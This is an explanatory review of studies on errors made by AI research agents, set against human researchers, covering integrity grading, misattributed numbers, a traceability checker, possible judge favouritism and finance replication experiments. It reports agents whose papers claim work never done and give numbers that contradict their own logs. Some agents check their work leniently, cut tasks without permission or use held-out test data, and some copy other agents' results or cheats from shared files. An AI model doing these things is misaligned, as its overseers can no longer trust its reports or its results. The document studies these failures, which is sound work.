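An AI judge, GPT-6 Astra, then graded each submission on three conditions. Integrity means the paper contains no invented or unverifiable claims. Completeness means the paper, code and records include everything the task required. Sufficiency means the work reaches the standard the scientist set. Under the main grading rule, a submission meets a condition only if it passes every criterion for that condition.

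None of the 135 submissions met all three conditions. Only one was complete, none reached the scientist's standard, and 114 failed on integrity. Three agents produced all 21 of the submissions that passed on integrity:

| Agent | Submissions that passed every integrity criterion | Submissions that passed at least 90% of them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 of 15 | 9 of 15 |
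| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 of 15 | 9 of 15 |
| Six other agents | 0 of 90 | 0 of 90 |

The other six were Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and three Chinese models with downloadable weights: DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3.

The most common integrity failure, found in 90 submissions, was a mismatch between the paper and its code. In 85 submissions, the reported numbers contradicted the agent's own records, and in 68, the paper claimed work the agent had not done. Only two submissions presented hard-coded values as computed results.

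Spending more time did not seem to help. GPT-6 Astra typically finished in 1.3 hours and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 19.5. Lee, Kim and colleagues found no relation between running time and the share of criteria passed among runs by the same agent.

### Agents that check their own work too leniently

To find out what went wrong, Lee, Kim and colleagues examined the working records of 64 submissions. Claude Opus 5 searched the records for three habits that the researchers had chosen in advance, and three of the researchers checked every label. In 58 records, the agent checked its work leniently, for example by treating a narrow check as proof that the whole task was done. In 34, it noticed that it had missed a requirement but reported the shortfall or settled for a weaker solution instead of fixing the problem. In 21, it reduced the task without permission, for example by running fewer experiments.

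These 64 records come from seven of the nine agents. The two missing agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, are among the three that ever passed on integrity. The third, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounts for all six records without lenient checking.

In one example of lenient checking, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of functions at two sizes, but its launch script included them at only one size. It then wrote a program to check that all the runs had finished, but the program read the list of scheduled runs instead of the original plan. The program reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned runs were missing.

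In another case, Claude Opus 4.8 declared its paper "verified end to end" and later searched the text for problems such as leftover placeholders and formatting errors. Hundreds of steps after declaring the paper verified, it noticed that a table listed only 17 of the method's 27 input features. Reading the finished text from start to finish revealed nine substantive errors that its automatic searches had missed.

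Some of the false statements are harmless. On a different problem, Claude Opus 4.8 reported that it had run every method with ten seeds, but it had run one of them only once. That method involves no randomness, so nine more runs would have given the same result.

The other two habits explain why papers fell short of the scientists' standard better than they explain the integrity failures. An agent that misses a target and says so has failed the task, but it has not made an experimental error. In one materials project, GPT-5.6 Sol's method missed the required efficiency and did worse than the comparison method on all three additional materials, and the agent reported the shortfall in the paper.

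### Where the unsupported numbers came from

Alfaqeeh and colleagues re-analysed all 540 of the judge's verdicts, four per submission, by criterion. The criteria that compare the paper with the underlying work failed most often. The check for agreement between paper and code failed in 52% of cases, and the check for traceable numbers failed in 38%. Checks for selective reporting failed in 5% of cases and checks for hard-coded values in 1%.

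They also say that the checks for test-set leakage almost never found any, but the benchmark's own tally lists 23 submissions (17%) in which the agent used held-out data during development. Leakage was less common than misreporting, but not rare. Luo and colleagues found none in 40 runs, but their data was much cleaner.

Many of the mismatches are small. One paper reported 400 rounds of training when the logs show 320, and another reported ten seeds when the agent had run nine. Lee, Kim and colleagues call failures like these claims of work never done, while Alfaqeeh and colleagues say the papers describe something close to what the agents did. Both descriptions are accurate, since the agent completed all but one of the ten runs reported.

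Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand and set aside 45 that were settings or other non-results. They traced 158 of the remaining 211 to the right result. Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 (89%) appeared in the agent's files only as a different quantity, and six had no source in the files. The sample included extra numbers that looked well supported, and correcting for this lowers the 89% to 81%.

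Based on the corrected figures, roughly a quarter to a third of all the numerical results in these papers lacked support. This estimate is uncertain because it rests on few papers, and the agents differed a great deal.

The wrong sources follow a few patterns:

| What the paper reports | Where the number occurs in the files |
|---|---|
| A fidelity of 0.9992 for the proposed method | A run of the comparison method |
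| An average error over three seeds | The error of one seed |
| An error of 0.045 for the proposed method | A standard deviation from a different run |
| An error of 0.144 for one version of the model | A different version |
| An overhead factor of 1.57 | A timing line that reads 1.57 seconds |

The last row looks like a coincidence. It is hard to see why an agent would copy a running time into a table of overheads, so the agent may have invented the 1.57, or computed it and never saved it.

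Coincidences like this are a serious problem for the four-in-five figure. Result files contain so many numbers that almost any plausible value will appear somewhere in them. Alfaqeeh and colleagues measured this by shifting reported numbers by seven units in the last decimal place, and about 88% of the altered values still matched something in the files. Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 appeared in the files, which is about as many as would be expected by chance if the agents had invented all of them.

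This doesn't mean the agents invented the numbers. In most of the rows above, the number belongs to a closely related quantity, as one would expect from a mix-up. But the evidence for misattribution is these close matches, not the 81%, and Alfaqeeh and colleagues don't count how many of the 47 were close, though they say only a few matched unrelated lines. Misattribution is probably still the more common error, but by an unknown margin.

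### How a checker can use context and decoys

Automatically searching the agent's files for each number in a paper is a poor way to detect misattribution, because a misattributed number is in the files by definition. In the hand-labelled samples, between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers passed this check.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore wrote a checker that also compares the words around each number. It contains no language model, so it always gives the same verdict on the same files. It takes evidence only from files that programs wrote, such as logs and tables of results, and ignores the agent's own prose. For a reported number, it collects the words in the surrounding text, or in the row label, column heading and caption if the number is in a table. For a number in the files, it collects the words in the label, the line and the file name. It then scores each pair of matching numbers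 by how many words they share:

$$s = \frac{|C \cap E|}{\sqrt{|C \cup E|}\,\sqrt{|C|}}$$

Here $C$ is the set of words around the reported number and $E$ is the set of words attached to the entry in the files. The numerator counts the shared words, and the denominator lowers the score of long, generic labels that would overlap with almost anything. If $C$ has eight words, $E$ has four, and they share three, the two sets contain nine different words and the score is 3/(3 × 2.83), or about 0.35. The checker requires a score of at least 0.12.

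A wrong number could still score well if it happens to match an entry with a suitable label. To guard against this, the checker repeats the search with up to ten decoys, which are slightly altered versions of the number. For a reported 0.4583, the decoys range from 0.4573 to 0.4593. The checker certifies the number only if it scores higher than every decoy.

In one paper, an agent reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits. The checker found 0.87487 in the files under a label that contains the words "entropy" and "bits". This match scored 0.38, higher than any decoy, and the checker certified the number. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000, which matched 24 entries. The best match was a configuration setting that scored only 0.11, so the checker did not certify the result. The human annotators reached the same conclusion in both cases.

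The checker certified 85 of the hand-labelled results, and 78 of those (92%) were traceable. But it certified only about a third of the traceable numbers. Most of the numbers it left uncertified were traceable, so a missing certificate is not evidence of an error. Claude Opus 5.5, working from the same evidence as the annotators, recognised 95% of the traceable numbers but also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with seven for the checker. Among the claims not used to tune the methods, the checker and Claude agreed in accepting 52, of which 51 were traceable.

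### How far to trust the integrity verdicts

GPT-6 Astra was both the judge and the most successful of the nine agents, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which came second on integrity, is also from OpenAI. The judge might therefore favour its own papers or those of a close relative. Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested this by having Claude Opus 5.5, another of the tested agents, regrade 30 submissions. It passed 12 of them, twice as many as GPT-6 Astra. These included seven that GPT-6 Astra had failed, and it failed one that GPT-6 Astra had passed. The two judges failed the following shares of the integrity criteria:

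| Developer of the agent | Judge: GPT-6 Astra | Judge: Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Anthropic | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Developers of the three Chinese models | 27.6% | 23.9% |

Claude Opus 5.5 was more lenient with every group, and most of all with Anthropic's agents. That extra leniency could be favouritism, but with only 30 submissions it could also be chance. Favouritism by GPT-6 Astra is unlikely to explain OpenAI's lead, since Anthropic's model ranked the three groups in the same order.

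The pass rate depends much more on the judge. Claude Opus 5.5 passed seven of the 24 sampled papers that GPT-6 Astra had failed. If it passed the same share of all 114 failures, about 33 more papers would pass and about 80 of the 135 would still fail, though this is a rough projection from a small sample.

Most of the failing papers would also fail under a looser grading rule. Each submission faced about 18 integrity criteria, and failing any one meant failing the whole condition. Under that rule, even a paper with an independent 95% chance of passing each criterion would have only about a 40% chance of passing all 18. But the judge recorded 469 failed criteria, or about four per failing paper. Requiring only 90% of the criteria raises the number of passing papers from 21 to 31.

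The integrity verdicts also lack human validation. Lee, Kim and colleagues asked the original scientists to read agents' papers, and the judge's verdicts matched all 41 of the scientists' judgments on whether a paper had achieved its goal. Of the major weaknesses that the scientists raised and the criteria covered, the judge agreed with 83%. But the scientists were asked about goals, weaknesses and scientific quality, not about whether the numbers matched the logs.

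The checker provides some independent evidence because it doesn't use a judge. Alfaqeeh and colleagues ran it on 99 of the submissions. It certified 76% of GPT-6 Astra's numbers and 63% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, compared with 8% to 17% for each of the other seven agents. In the labelled sample, the checker found about half of the traceable numbers both for GPT-5.6 Sol and for the others. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore conclude that the OpenAI agents' numbers are more traceable, not just easier for the checker to match.

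That argument doesn't work because they chose the sample so that the checker had certified about 40% of the numbers from each paper, which pushes the result towards the same value for every agent. A checker that finds only half of the traceable numbers also couldn't certify 76% of any agent's numbers, so it must work better on the OpenAI agents' files. Perhaps those files have clearer labels, in which case some of the gap comes from labelling.

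The same doubt applies to Claude Opus 5.5, which did well with the judge but had only 14% of its numbers certified. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest that it reports its headline results correctly and is less careful with the rest. Only two or three of the judge's criteria for each paper cover whether numbers can be traced, so it would miss errors in less prominent places. But some of the uncertified numbers turned out to be traceable, and nobody has labelled enough of this agent's numbers to settle the question.

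### Misreported numbers in human papers

The best-known figures for human researchers come from statcheck, a program that checks statistics in psychology papers. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect. It can be calculated from the test statistic and the degrees of freedom (which reflect sample size), and papers usually report both. Statcheck recalculates the p-value from these and compares it with the reported one, allowing for rounding.

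Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, ran statcheck on 258,105 p-values from 16,695 articles. At least one p-value was inconsistent in 49.6% of the articles, and in 12.9% an inconsistency changed whether a result counted as statistically significant. Of the individual p-values, 9.7% were inconsistent, and 1.4% were inconsistent in a way that changed significance. The 9.7% is close to the 10.7% of inconsistent results that Shepperd and colleagues found in machine learning papers with a similar check. But 9.7% may be slightly too high. Statcheck found more inconsistencies than a manual check of the same 49 articles, partly because it counts "p = .000" as an error.

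Errors that change whether a result is significant are more common among p-values reported as significant (1.56%) than among those reported as non-significant (0.97%). Researchers may be less likely to double-check a result they hoped for, or journals may prefer papers with significant results. Nobody has reported whether agents' misattributed numbers show the same pattern.

But statcheck doesn't measure misattribution. It uses only the paper, so it can detect that numbers disagree but not which one is wrong or where it came from. If someone types a test statistic as 1.203 instead of 12.03, statcheck will flag a correct p-value. If someone copies a complete set of statistics from the wrong experiment, the numbers will agree with each other and statcheck will find nothing. GRIM, another test from psychology, has the same limit because it flags only averages that are impossible for the stated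 number of people. For example, the average of whole-number ratings from 20 people must be a multiple of 0.05, so it can't be 3.47. An average from the wrong group of 20 people would pass.

A closer match is *Analytic reproducibility in articles receiving open data badges* (Hardwicke, Bohn and colleagues, 2021), which used the public data from 25 psychology articles to repeat the analyses behind 789 reported values. At first, 16 of the articles had at least one value that was off by 10% or more. After the original researchers had a chance to help, ten articles still had errors of that size, in 37 values (5%). None seemed to affect a conclusion. The most common cause was an unclear or incomplete description of the analysis, but there were also typing errors and faulty data files.

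*Data availability, reusability, and analytic reproducibility* (2018), an earlier study of 35 articles in another psychology journal, had a similar outcome. Only 31% of the articles were reproducible without help from their authors. According to Hardwicke and colleagues, 64 of the 1,324 values (5%) still could not be reproduced at the end of the study.

A rate of 5% is far below that in the agents' papers, where a quarter to a third of the numbers were unsupported, but the human studies used a much looser standard. They ignored differences under 10%, while the annotators of the agents' papers allowed only for rounding. The gap between 91.2% and 89.4% in the example at the start of this section would have counted as minor in the human studies. The psychologists could also explain what they had done, their papers had passed peer review, and Hardwicke and colleagues chose fairly simple analyses.

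These differences probably don't account for the whole gap, so most of the tested agents may well misreport numbers more often than human researchers do. But the best agent, GPT-6 Astra, failed none of the criteria on the traceability of numbers in its 15 papers. GPT-6 Astra judged these papers itself, but Claude Opus 5.5 also found very few integrity faults in the papers by OpenAI's agents.

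## Same data, same question: how agents' and humans' estimates differ

The comparisons so far are mostly between agents' papers and quite different papers by people. The closest to a controlled comparison is from finance, where three economists gave a language model a task that 164 human teams had already done with the same data. The model produced far fewer absurd estimates than the teams did, and on some questions its estimates varied much less. But its estimates agreed largely because it made the same choices across runs, and those choices could be wrong.

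These figures come from finance, so they are weak evidence about error rates in machine learning papers. The way choices affect results should carry over, though. Machine learning researchers also have to pick a measure, decide which data to leave out and settle on a method of analysis, and each choice can change the answer. They do have the advantage of often being able to rerun an experiment, which economists can't do with past events.

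### 164 teams and 720 million trades

*Nonstandard Errors* (2024) describes the Finance Crowd Analysis Project, or #fincap, which Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues ran in 2021. The German exchange operator Deutsche Börse supplied records of 720 million trades from 2002 to 2018 in EuroStoxx 50 futures, which are contracts on an index of large euro-area companies. Each team tested six hypotheses, each stating that some feature of the market had not changed over time. For each hypothesis, the team chose its own measure, estimated the average yearly change in percent and gave a standard error, the usual allowance for chance variation in the data. The organisers promised co-authorship to everyone who finished, so no team needed an impressive result.

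Some questions were simple. A team could find the clients' share of trading volume by using a field in the data that marks client trades. Market efficiency, meaning how closely prices follow a random walk, was harder to measure. Some teams used autocorrelation (how well one price change predicts the next), and others used a variance ratio, which compares price movements over long and short intervals. Teams also had to choose how long those intervals should be, how to treat outliers and how to estimate a trend. Each choice is called a decision fork, and the full sequence is called an analysis path.

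The teams produced different estimates from the same data. Menkveld and colleagues call this spread the nonstandard error and measure it by the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the estimates. For market efficiency, the median estimate was a fall of 1.1% a year, with an interquartile range of 6.7 percentage points. The median standard error was 2.5 points, which would by itself produce an interquartile range of about 3.4 points.

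"Nonstandard Errors" describes the variation between teams' estimates as "erratic as opposed to erroneous", because no analysis path is right in an absolute sense. Some estimates were surely erroneous too, such as one team's finding that market efficiency had risen by 74,491% a year. The spread was smaller among teams with more reproducible code and among papers that reviewers rated more highly, which suggests that mistakes caused part of it.

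### One model, run 158 times

Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026), in *AI “Errors”*, gave the same assignment to GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025. Confidentiality rules kept them from sending the trades to the model, so they gave it the project instructions, a description of the data and a few sample lines. The model wrote a program, which the researchers ran on their own computers. If the program crashed or gave incomplete results, the model received the error message and tried again, up to eight times. The researchers collected estimates from 158 runs.

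The table shows the estimates in percent per year and the interquartile ranges in percentage points. Realised spread is roughly the profit that traders earn by offering to buy and sell, and gross trading revenue is what clients as a group gain or lose on their trades.

| Hypothesis | Median, agents | Median, humans | Interquartile range, agents | Interquartile range, humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
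| *Simple* | | | | |
| H3: client share of volume | −3.7 | −3.3 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| H5: client use of market orders | 0.5 | 0.0 | 4.1 | 0.8 |
| *Complex* | | | | |
| H1: market efficiency | −0.2 | −1.1 | 4.2 | 6.7 |
| H2: realised spread | −0.2 | 0.0 | 8.4 | 7.5 |
| H4: client realised spread | −0.8 | 0.1 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| H6: client gross trading revenue | 1.0 | 0.0 | 4.5 | 21.4 |

Huang and colleagues compared the agents' and humans' estimates with an Anderson-Darling test, which checks whether two samples could plausibly come from the same distribution. They found a clear difference for every hypothesis except H2. Because the test compares whole distributions, it can detect a difference even when the medians are close. The largest difference was on client volume, where the medians are only 0.4 points apart but the agents' estimates are almost identical to each other.

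In these estimates, the agents' spread was lower than the humans' on only three of the six hypotheses, although the abstract of *AI “Errors”* describes it as markedly lower. The two groups' medians moved further apart on three of the four complex questions, by about one percentage point each, which is small compared with the spread within either group.

The estimates differ most clearly at the extremes. On H4, the lowest human estimate was a fall of 6,275,383% a year, and the lowest agent estimate was a fall of 96%. On H6, the human estimates ranged from −8,254% to 1,119%, while the agents' ranged from −42% to 33%. Some of the human extremes may come from misunderstandings, since some teams hadn't realised they should report annual figures. The agents also had an automatic check that rejected missing or infinite values and suspicious zeros, though it wouldn't have rejected a finite number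 for being too large.

The exception is H5, which concerns the share of client trades made through market orders, which execute immediately at the best available price. In about a tenth of the agents' runs, the estimated growth in this share was 120% a year or more, and the highest estimate was 981%. Only a tenth of the human teams reported growth above 1%. A share can't grow by 120% a year for long, because even one that started at 1% would pass 100% within six years.

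These estimates look like plain mistakes. One possible cause is that the field identifying market orders was available only from November 2009. A program that counts the earlier, unmarked trades as other kinds of order will produce a false steep rise. The model's instructions included the date, so a careful researcher could have avoided this error.

### Tracing the gap to decision forks

To find out which choices separated the agents from the humans, Huang and colleagues used a list of common decision points that Menkveld and colleagues had drawn up. For market efficiency, the list has seven decision points with two to five options each, which makes 1,440 possible combinations. The human teams had described their choices in a survey. For the agents, Huang and colleagues used a separate call to GPT-5.2 to match each program to the list.

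A fork can explain a gap between two groups only if it changes the estimates and the groups choose differently at it. The researchers therefore multiply the two effects:

$$I = \beta \times (w_A - w_H)$$

Here $\beta$ is the change in the typical estimate when someone picks a given option, and $w_A$ and $w_H$ are the shares of agents and humans who pick it.

They test the method on an invented case with two forks, each with a left and a right option:

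| Path | Average estimate | Humans | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, then left | 0 | 36% | 16% |
| Left, then right | 2 | 24% | 24% |
| Right, then left | 8 | 24% | 24% |
| Right, then right | 10 | 16% | 36% |

The humans' overall average is 4 and the agents' is 6. At each fork, 40% of humans and 60% of agents go right, a difference of 0.2. Going right adds 8 at the first fork and 2 at the second, so the first fork contributes 8 × 0.2 = 1.6 to the 2-point gap and the second contributes 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. Huang and colleagues use medians of simulated estimates instead of averages, and get 1.61 and 0.50.

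With real data, it is harder to divide the gap among individual choices, because people who choose one option often choose certain others with it. The method then shows which choices are associated with the gap, but it can't prove that any one of them caused it.

The choices on market efficiency differed a great deal:

| Choice | Humans | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Fit a straight-line trend | 36% | 100% |
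| Average the relative changes from one period to the next | 58% | 0% |
| Analyse daily data | 32% | 1% |
| Trim or cap outliers | 34% | 0% |
| Remove trades near the market's opening or close | 24% | 0% |

The method of estimating the trend mattered most. Averaging relative changes lowers the median estimate by 2.83 points, and agents chose it 58 percentage points less often than humans did, so it contributes about 1.6 points (2.83 × 0.58) to the difference between their estimates. The treatment of outliers contributes 0.2 points.

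Some of these habits may come from the experiment rather than the model. The agents' instructions included a technical requirement to compute the measures month by month, which may have steered them away from daily data. The agents also never saw the trades, which made outliers hard to notice. The habits also vary by model. Huang and colleagues report the choices of four OpenAI models together. Subtracting the GPT-5.2 runs leaves 462 runs by the other three models, about 37% of which averaged relative changes.

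The strongest evidence that agents' estimates vary less than humans' comes from a recalculation in which Huang and colleagues matched each human team and each agent run to the closest path on the list, then computed the estimate that path would give. The agents' recalculated estimates had a narrower range on all six hypotheses. On market efficiency, the range was 3.5 points for the agents and 28.2 for the humans. The medians on that hypothesis also moved much further apart, to a rise of 3.5% a year for the agents and a fall of 4.8% for the humans.

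The recalculated estimates differ from the ones that people and agents reported. On H6, the human range grows from 21.4 to more than 60,000 points, perhaps because the real teams had noticed absurd values and changed how they handled outliers. The recalculation also replaces each agent's program with a standard one, which makes it good for comparing choices but hides any coding errors. On H5, the agents' range falls from 4.1 to zero, so their listed choices can't explain the spread in their actual estimates.

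### Is a deviation from humans an error?

*AI “Errors”* defines an AI error as a systematic deviation from the distribution of human results. Huang and colleagues use human practice as the standard because the field accepts it. They take no position on whether a given deviation is right or wrong, and they concede that some deviations correct a human mistake.

Huang and colleagues give the example of the method most human teams used, which was to average relative changes. Suppose a noisy daily measure goes from 100 to 50 and back to 100. The relative changes are −50% and +100%, so the average is a rise of 25% a day, although the measure ended where it began. Scaling this up to a year gives an absurd figure. Huang and colleagues trace the problem to Jensen's inequality, which implies that averaging before a nonlinear calculation such as compounding gives a different answer from averaging afterwards.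 In the recalculated human estimates, the problem led to enormous declines in market efficiency and large increases in client volume. GPT-5.2 avoided it by fitting a straight line every time. This counts as an AI error under the paper's definition, though Huang and colleagues welcome it because it removes a bias. In a blog post also called *AI "Errors"*, Menkveld writes that the AI estimates are recognizable because they have no left tail.

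O'Donovan (2026), in a discussion of *AI "Errors"* at a finance conference, proposed using "error" for a clear mistake, such as a bug or a wrong unit, and "divergence" for a defensible choice that most humans don't make. By these definitions, the straight-line trend is a divergence and the growth rates above 120% on H5 are probably errors. This distinction is better suited to counting experimental errors, but someone would have to inspect each program to apply it.

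Huang and colleagues also tested whether poor work by some human teams explained the gap, by repeating the comparison with only the best teams. They kept teams in the top quarter for research credentials, reproducible code and reviewers' ratings, which left eight. These teams' median recalculated estimate for market efficiency was a fall of 4.5% a year, close to the 4.8% fall for all teams and far from the agents' 3.5% rise. This suggests that weak teams did not cause the difference, but O'Donovan points out that eight teams provide little statistical power. The best teams may also share their field's bad habits. Compared with these teams, the agents no longer had a consistently narrower range of estimates. On H2 the agents' range was 9.1 points and the best teams' was 2.1, and on H4 the ranges were 6.4 and 3.4.

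O'Donovan's other objection is that the two spreads measure different things. The human spread is between people with different training, skill and preferences, while the agents' spread is between repeated runs of one model, which is more like asking a single economist to redo the analysis on 158 different days. One would expect the agents' spread to be narrower, whichever group does better research. The people also had to justify their choices in a short paper, while the agents only had to deliver a program. The experiment therefore only partly meets the first condition for a fair comparison, that both groups do the same task.

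### 150 agents that could see the data

In *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave agents more freedom, letting each one explore the data, revise its code and write a full report. They ran 150 copies of the coding agent Claude Code, 100 on Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 model and 50 on Opus 4.6. The data covered trading from 2015 to 2024 in SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Only one of the study's six hypotheses, on market efficiency, matched one in #fincap, and no human teams did the same task.

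These agents disagreed mainly about what to measure. When asked whether daily trading volume had changed, 90 agents measured it in dollars and found a rise of about 6.1% a year, while the other 60 measured it in shares and found a fall of about 4.6% a year. Both answers can be right, because the price of SPY rose steeply over the period, so fewer shares could be worth more dollars. The interquartile range was 10.7 percentage points across all the agents but at most 0.25 within each group. The choice of measure explains 95% of the variation in the estimates.

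Across the six hypotheses, the interquartile range of the agents' estimates was 0.6 to 15 times the median agent's standard error. For the human teams in #fincap, the same ratio was about 0.8 to 2.7. The comparison is rough because the data and questions differ, but it does not suggest that agents always agree more closely than people do.

The Claude agents did not share some of GPT-5.2's habits. They analysed daily data in 86% of cases, and 15% of them treated outliers in some way. This fits the suspicion that the instructions and the hidden data had shaped GPT-5.2's choices. But the Claude agents also preferred trend lines, with all 150 fitting one and none averaging relative changes. Gao and Xiao note that their instructions, which asked for an average change per year in percentage points, may have encouraged this.

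The agents' choice of method also varied by model. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents used autocorrelation and all of the Opus agents used the variance ratio. A later paper, *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026), added 35 agents running on OpenAI's Codex models, and 34 of them measured trading volume in shares. A researcher who used only these agents would see almost all of them agree that volume had fallen, and might never notice that the question had a second reasonable answer.

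Varying the instructions can also widen the spread of agents' estimates. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) varied the model and the framing of the task on three datasets, and independent runs often reached opposite conclusions about the same hypothesis. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) gave agents different political outlooks and had them analyse immigration data that 42 human teams had already studied. The agents reproduced 72% of the gap between the estimates of human teams with different ideologies. Agents can therefore make many of the analytic choices that people make, though they often make only a few of them when given a plain request.

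### Agreement by imitation

Like #fincap, the Claude experiment had further stages in which agents received feedback and could revise their work. In the first, two AI reviewers criticised each report. In response, 42% of the agents changed at least one measure, but the spread of estimates stayed almost the same because about as many estimates moved away from the median as towards it.

Each agent then received the five highest-rated reports, which had a much larger effect. The interquartile range for price impact, a measure of how far trades move prices, fell from 10.3 to 2.1 points as nearly every agent adopted the measure used in four of the five reports. The range for market efficiency rose from 2.4 to 5.7 points because the reports introduced a version of the variance ratio that the agents applied inconsistently.

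The revisions on trading volume suggest that the agents were copying without much thought. Two of the example reports counted dollars, two counted shares and one counted trades. Of the 90 agents that had counted dollars, 78 switched to shares, while 41 of the 60 counting shares switched to dollars. Only 14 of the 150 kept their original measure, and the overall spread stayed the same. Most of these changes had no analytical reason.

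Human researchers' estimates also moved closer together after feedback. In #fincap, the spread of their estimates fell by 47.2% over all the stages, which included reading the five best papers. Some teams may have been copying too, but the convergence was gradual. Written reviews also seem to have contributed to it, whereas the AI reviews had no such effect.

Agents may also copy each other without being asked to. In Gao and Xiao's trial runs, where agents could access each other's files, some found and copied the others' results. Gao and Xiao kept the agents in isolated workspaces for the main experiment. Vaid's agents likewise copied cheats from a shared record. Agents that share files therefore can't be treated as independent researchers.

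### Why shared errors do not average out

People often handle disagreement by taking an average, on the assumption that individual errors will cancel. How well this works depends on how similar the errors are. Suppose that $N$ estimates each have an error with variance $s^2$, and that the errors of any two estimates have a correlation of $r$. The variance of their average is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by $N^2$. There are $N$ variances of $s^2$ and $N(N-1)$ covariances of $rs^2$, so

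$$\text{Var}(\text{average}) = \frac{N s^2 + N(N-1)\, r s^2}{N^2} = s^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{N}\right)$$

As $N$ grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, but the first stays at $r$ however many estimates there are.

The following example uses 100 estimates and two invented correlations:

| | $r = 0.1$ | $r = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the average | 0.109 $s^2$ | 0.604 $s^2$ |
| Typical error of the average | 0.33 $s$ | 0.78 $s$ |
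| Number of independent estimates that would do as well | 9.2 | 1.7 |
| Visible spread among the 100 estimates (standard deviation) | 0.95 $s$ | 0.63 $s$ |

With a correlation of 0.6, the average of a hundred estimates is less accurate than the average of two independent ones. The last row shows why this is easy to miss. An error that all the estimates share moves them together, so the expected variance among them is only $s^2(1-r)$. The second group therefore looks about a third more consistent than the first, although its individual estimates are just as inaccurate and its average is more than twice as far off.

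Nobody has measured $r$ for the errors of agents or humans on a task like this, since that would require knowing the true answers. Menkveld and colleagues put the average correlation between the human teams' test statistics at 0.02 to 0.22, depending on the hypothesis. That figure covers chance variation in the data all the teams shared, but not the mistakes of method that many of them made, such as averaging relative changes. Because of those common mistakes, human errors are not independent either. The correlation is probably higher for repeated runs of one model, because the runs make so many of the same choices.

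Using several models should help where they tend to make different choices. Adding Claude agents to a group of Codex agents would have revealed the two meanings of trading volume. It would not have helped with the choice between trend lines and relative changes, because all the Claude agents fitted trend lines, as did GPT-5.2. Fitting trend lines happens to be a good choice, but using several models would also fail to reveal a bad choice that they shared.

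In Gao and Xiao's later paper, one agent instead lists every choice it can find in a published study, a second rules out the invalid options, a third runs a large set of the remaining combinations, and a fourth checks the code. Gao and Xiao tried this on ten papers from a management journal, at a median cost of $56 each. The agents reproduced all ten papers' original estimates, but the share of valid analyses that supported a paper's conclusion ranged from 0% to 78%. Listing the choices systematically avoids the waste of having 150 agents rediscover the same few. It still depends on the judgement of the agents that write and screen the list, and any option they don't think of goes untested.

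## Errors of design and interpretation

A study's conclusion can be wrong even if the experiment ran without a bug and the paper reports every number correctly. The experiment may be unable to answer its question, as when the agents in FIRE-Bench left demographic clues in the medical notes, or the researcher may conclude more than the result supports. AI research agents often make both kinds of error. Human researchers seem to be about as prone to one common error of interpretation, treating a statistically non-significant result as proof that there is no effect. For badly designed experiments, no human rate is available for comparison.

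### Two unpublished research questions

Most tests of agents give them a score to improve, which settles much of the experimental design in advance. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, instead uses what they call a shadow evaluation. An agent receives the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, and the researchers who wrote the paper grade the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the findings, and the graders have already spent months on the question.

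Kirgis and colleagues did this with two submissions to NeurIPS 2026. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, separate GPU credit, and web access. On a scale from 1 to 6, one paper got a 2 (reject) and the other a 1 (strong reject).

The first question was whether a language model's persona, meaning its stable patterns of behaviour, can be broken down into traits that researchers can measure and control separately. The agent had to test this using the changes that further training, for example on cheerful text, makes to a model's weights (the numbers it has learned). It chose five traits (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical) and measured each mainly by the share of the model's words that appeared on a list for that trait. David Africa, who graded the paper, called this potentially circular. A model trained on cheerful text will use more cheerful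 words whether or not anything else about its behaviour has changed, so the measure could show success even if the method gave no real control.

The second question concerned TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. Its accuracy can drop unnoticed when new data differs from the examples it was given. The agent had to design an alarm that used the model's internal workings to detect such drops. It tried several internal signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. The grader, Viet Nguyen, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The agent had also tested mostly on artificial changes to the data. The simpler alarm it eventually recommended had an AUC of 0.76 on those changes but only 0.60 on real ones (guessing would score 0.5).

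Both agents had started with reasonable hypotheses, which the graders said resembled their own early approaches. But good early ideas are weak evidence of good research. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes earlier tests in which reviewers found a language model's ideas more novel than human researchers' ideas. After experts carried out the ideas, that advantage disappeared, and reviewers rated the projects based on human ideas higher.

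### How the agents went wrong

Kirgis and colleagues identified five failure modes from the logs. The agents misjudged how much evidence a publishable paper needs. When a design proved weak, they didn't think of a better one. They made small changes to a failing approach but never abandoned it and started again. They managed their time and money badly. They also followed their instructions, such as the page limit, less closely as the days passed.

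Bad budgeting and overlong papers aren't experimental errors, but the other failures led the agents to test ideas poorly and then believe the results. The agent studying personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration and three methods. It stopped after five hours, when the first method had given some positive results. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches within fourteen hours. The agents tended to try their most ambitious idea first, on a small dataset, so a quick rejection pushed them towards weaker ideas. A failed test on a small dataset says little about whether the idea is good. Both agents finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent, so a shortage of money doesn't explain the small tests. (The agents in *Into the Unknown* also cut their experiments down without permission.)

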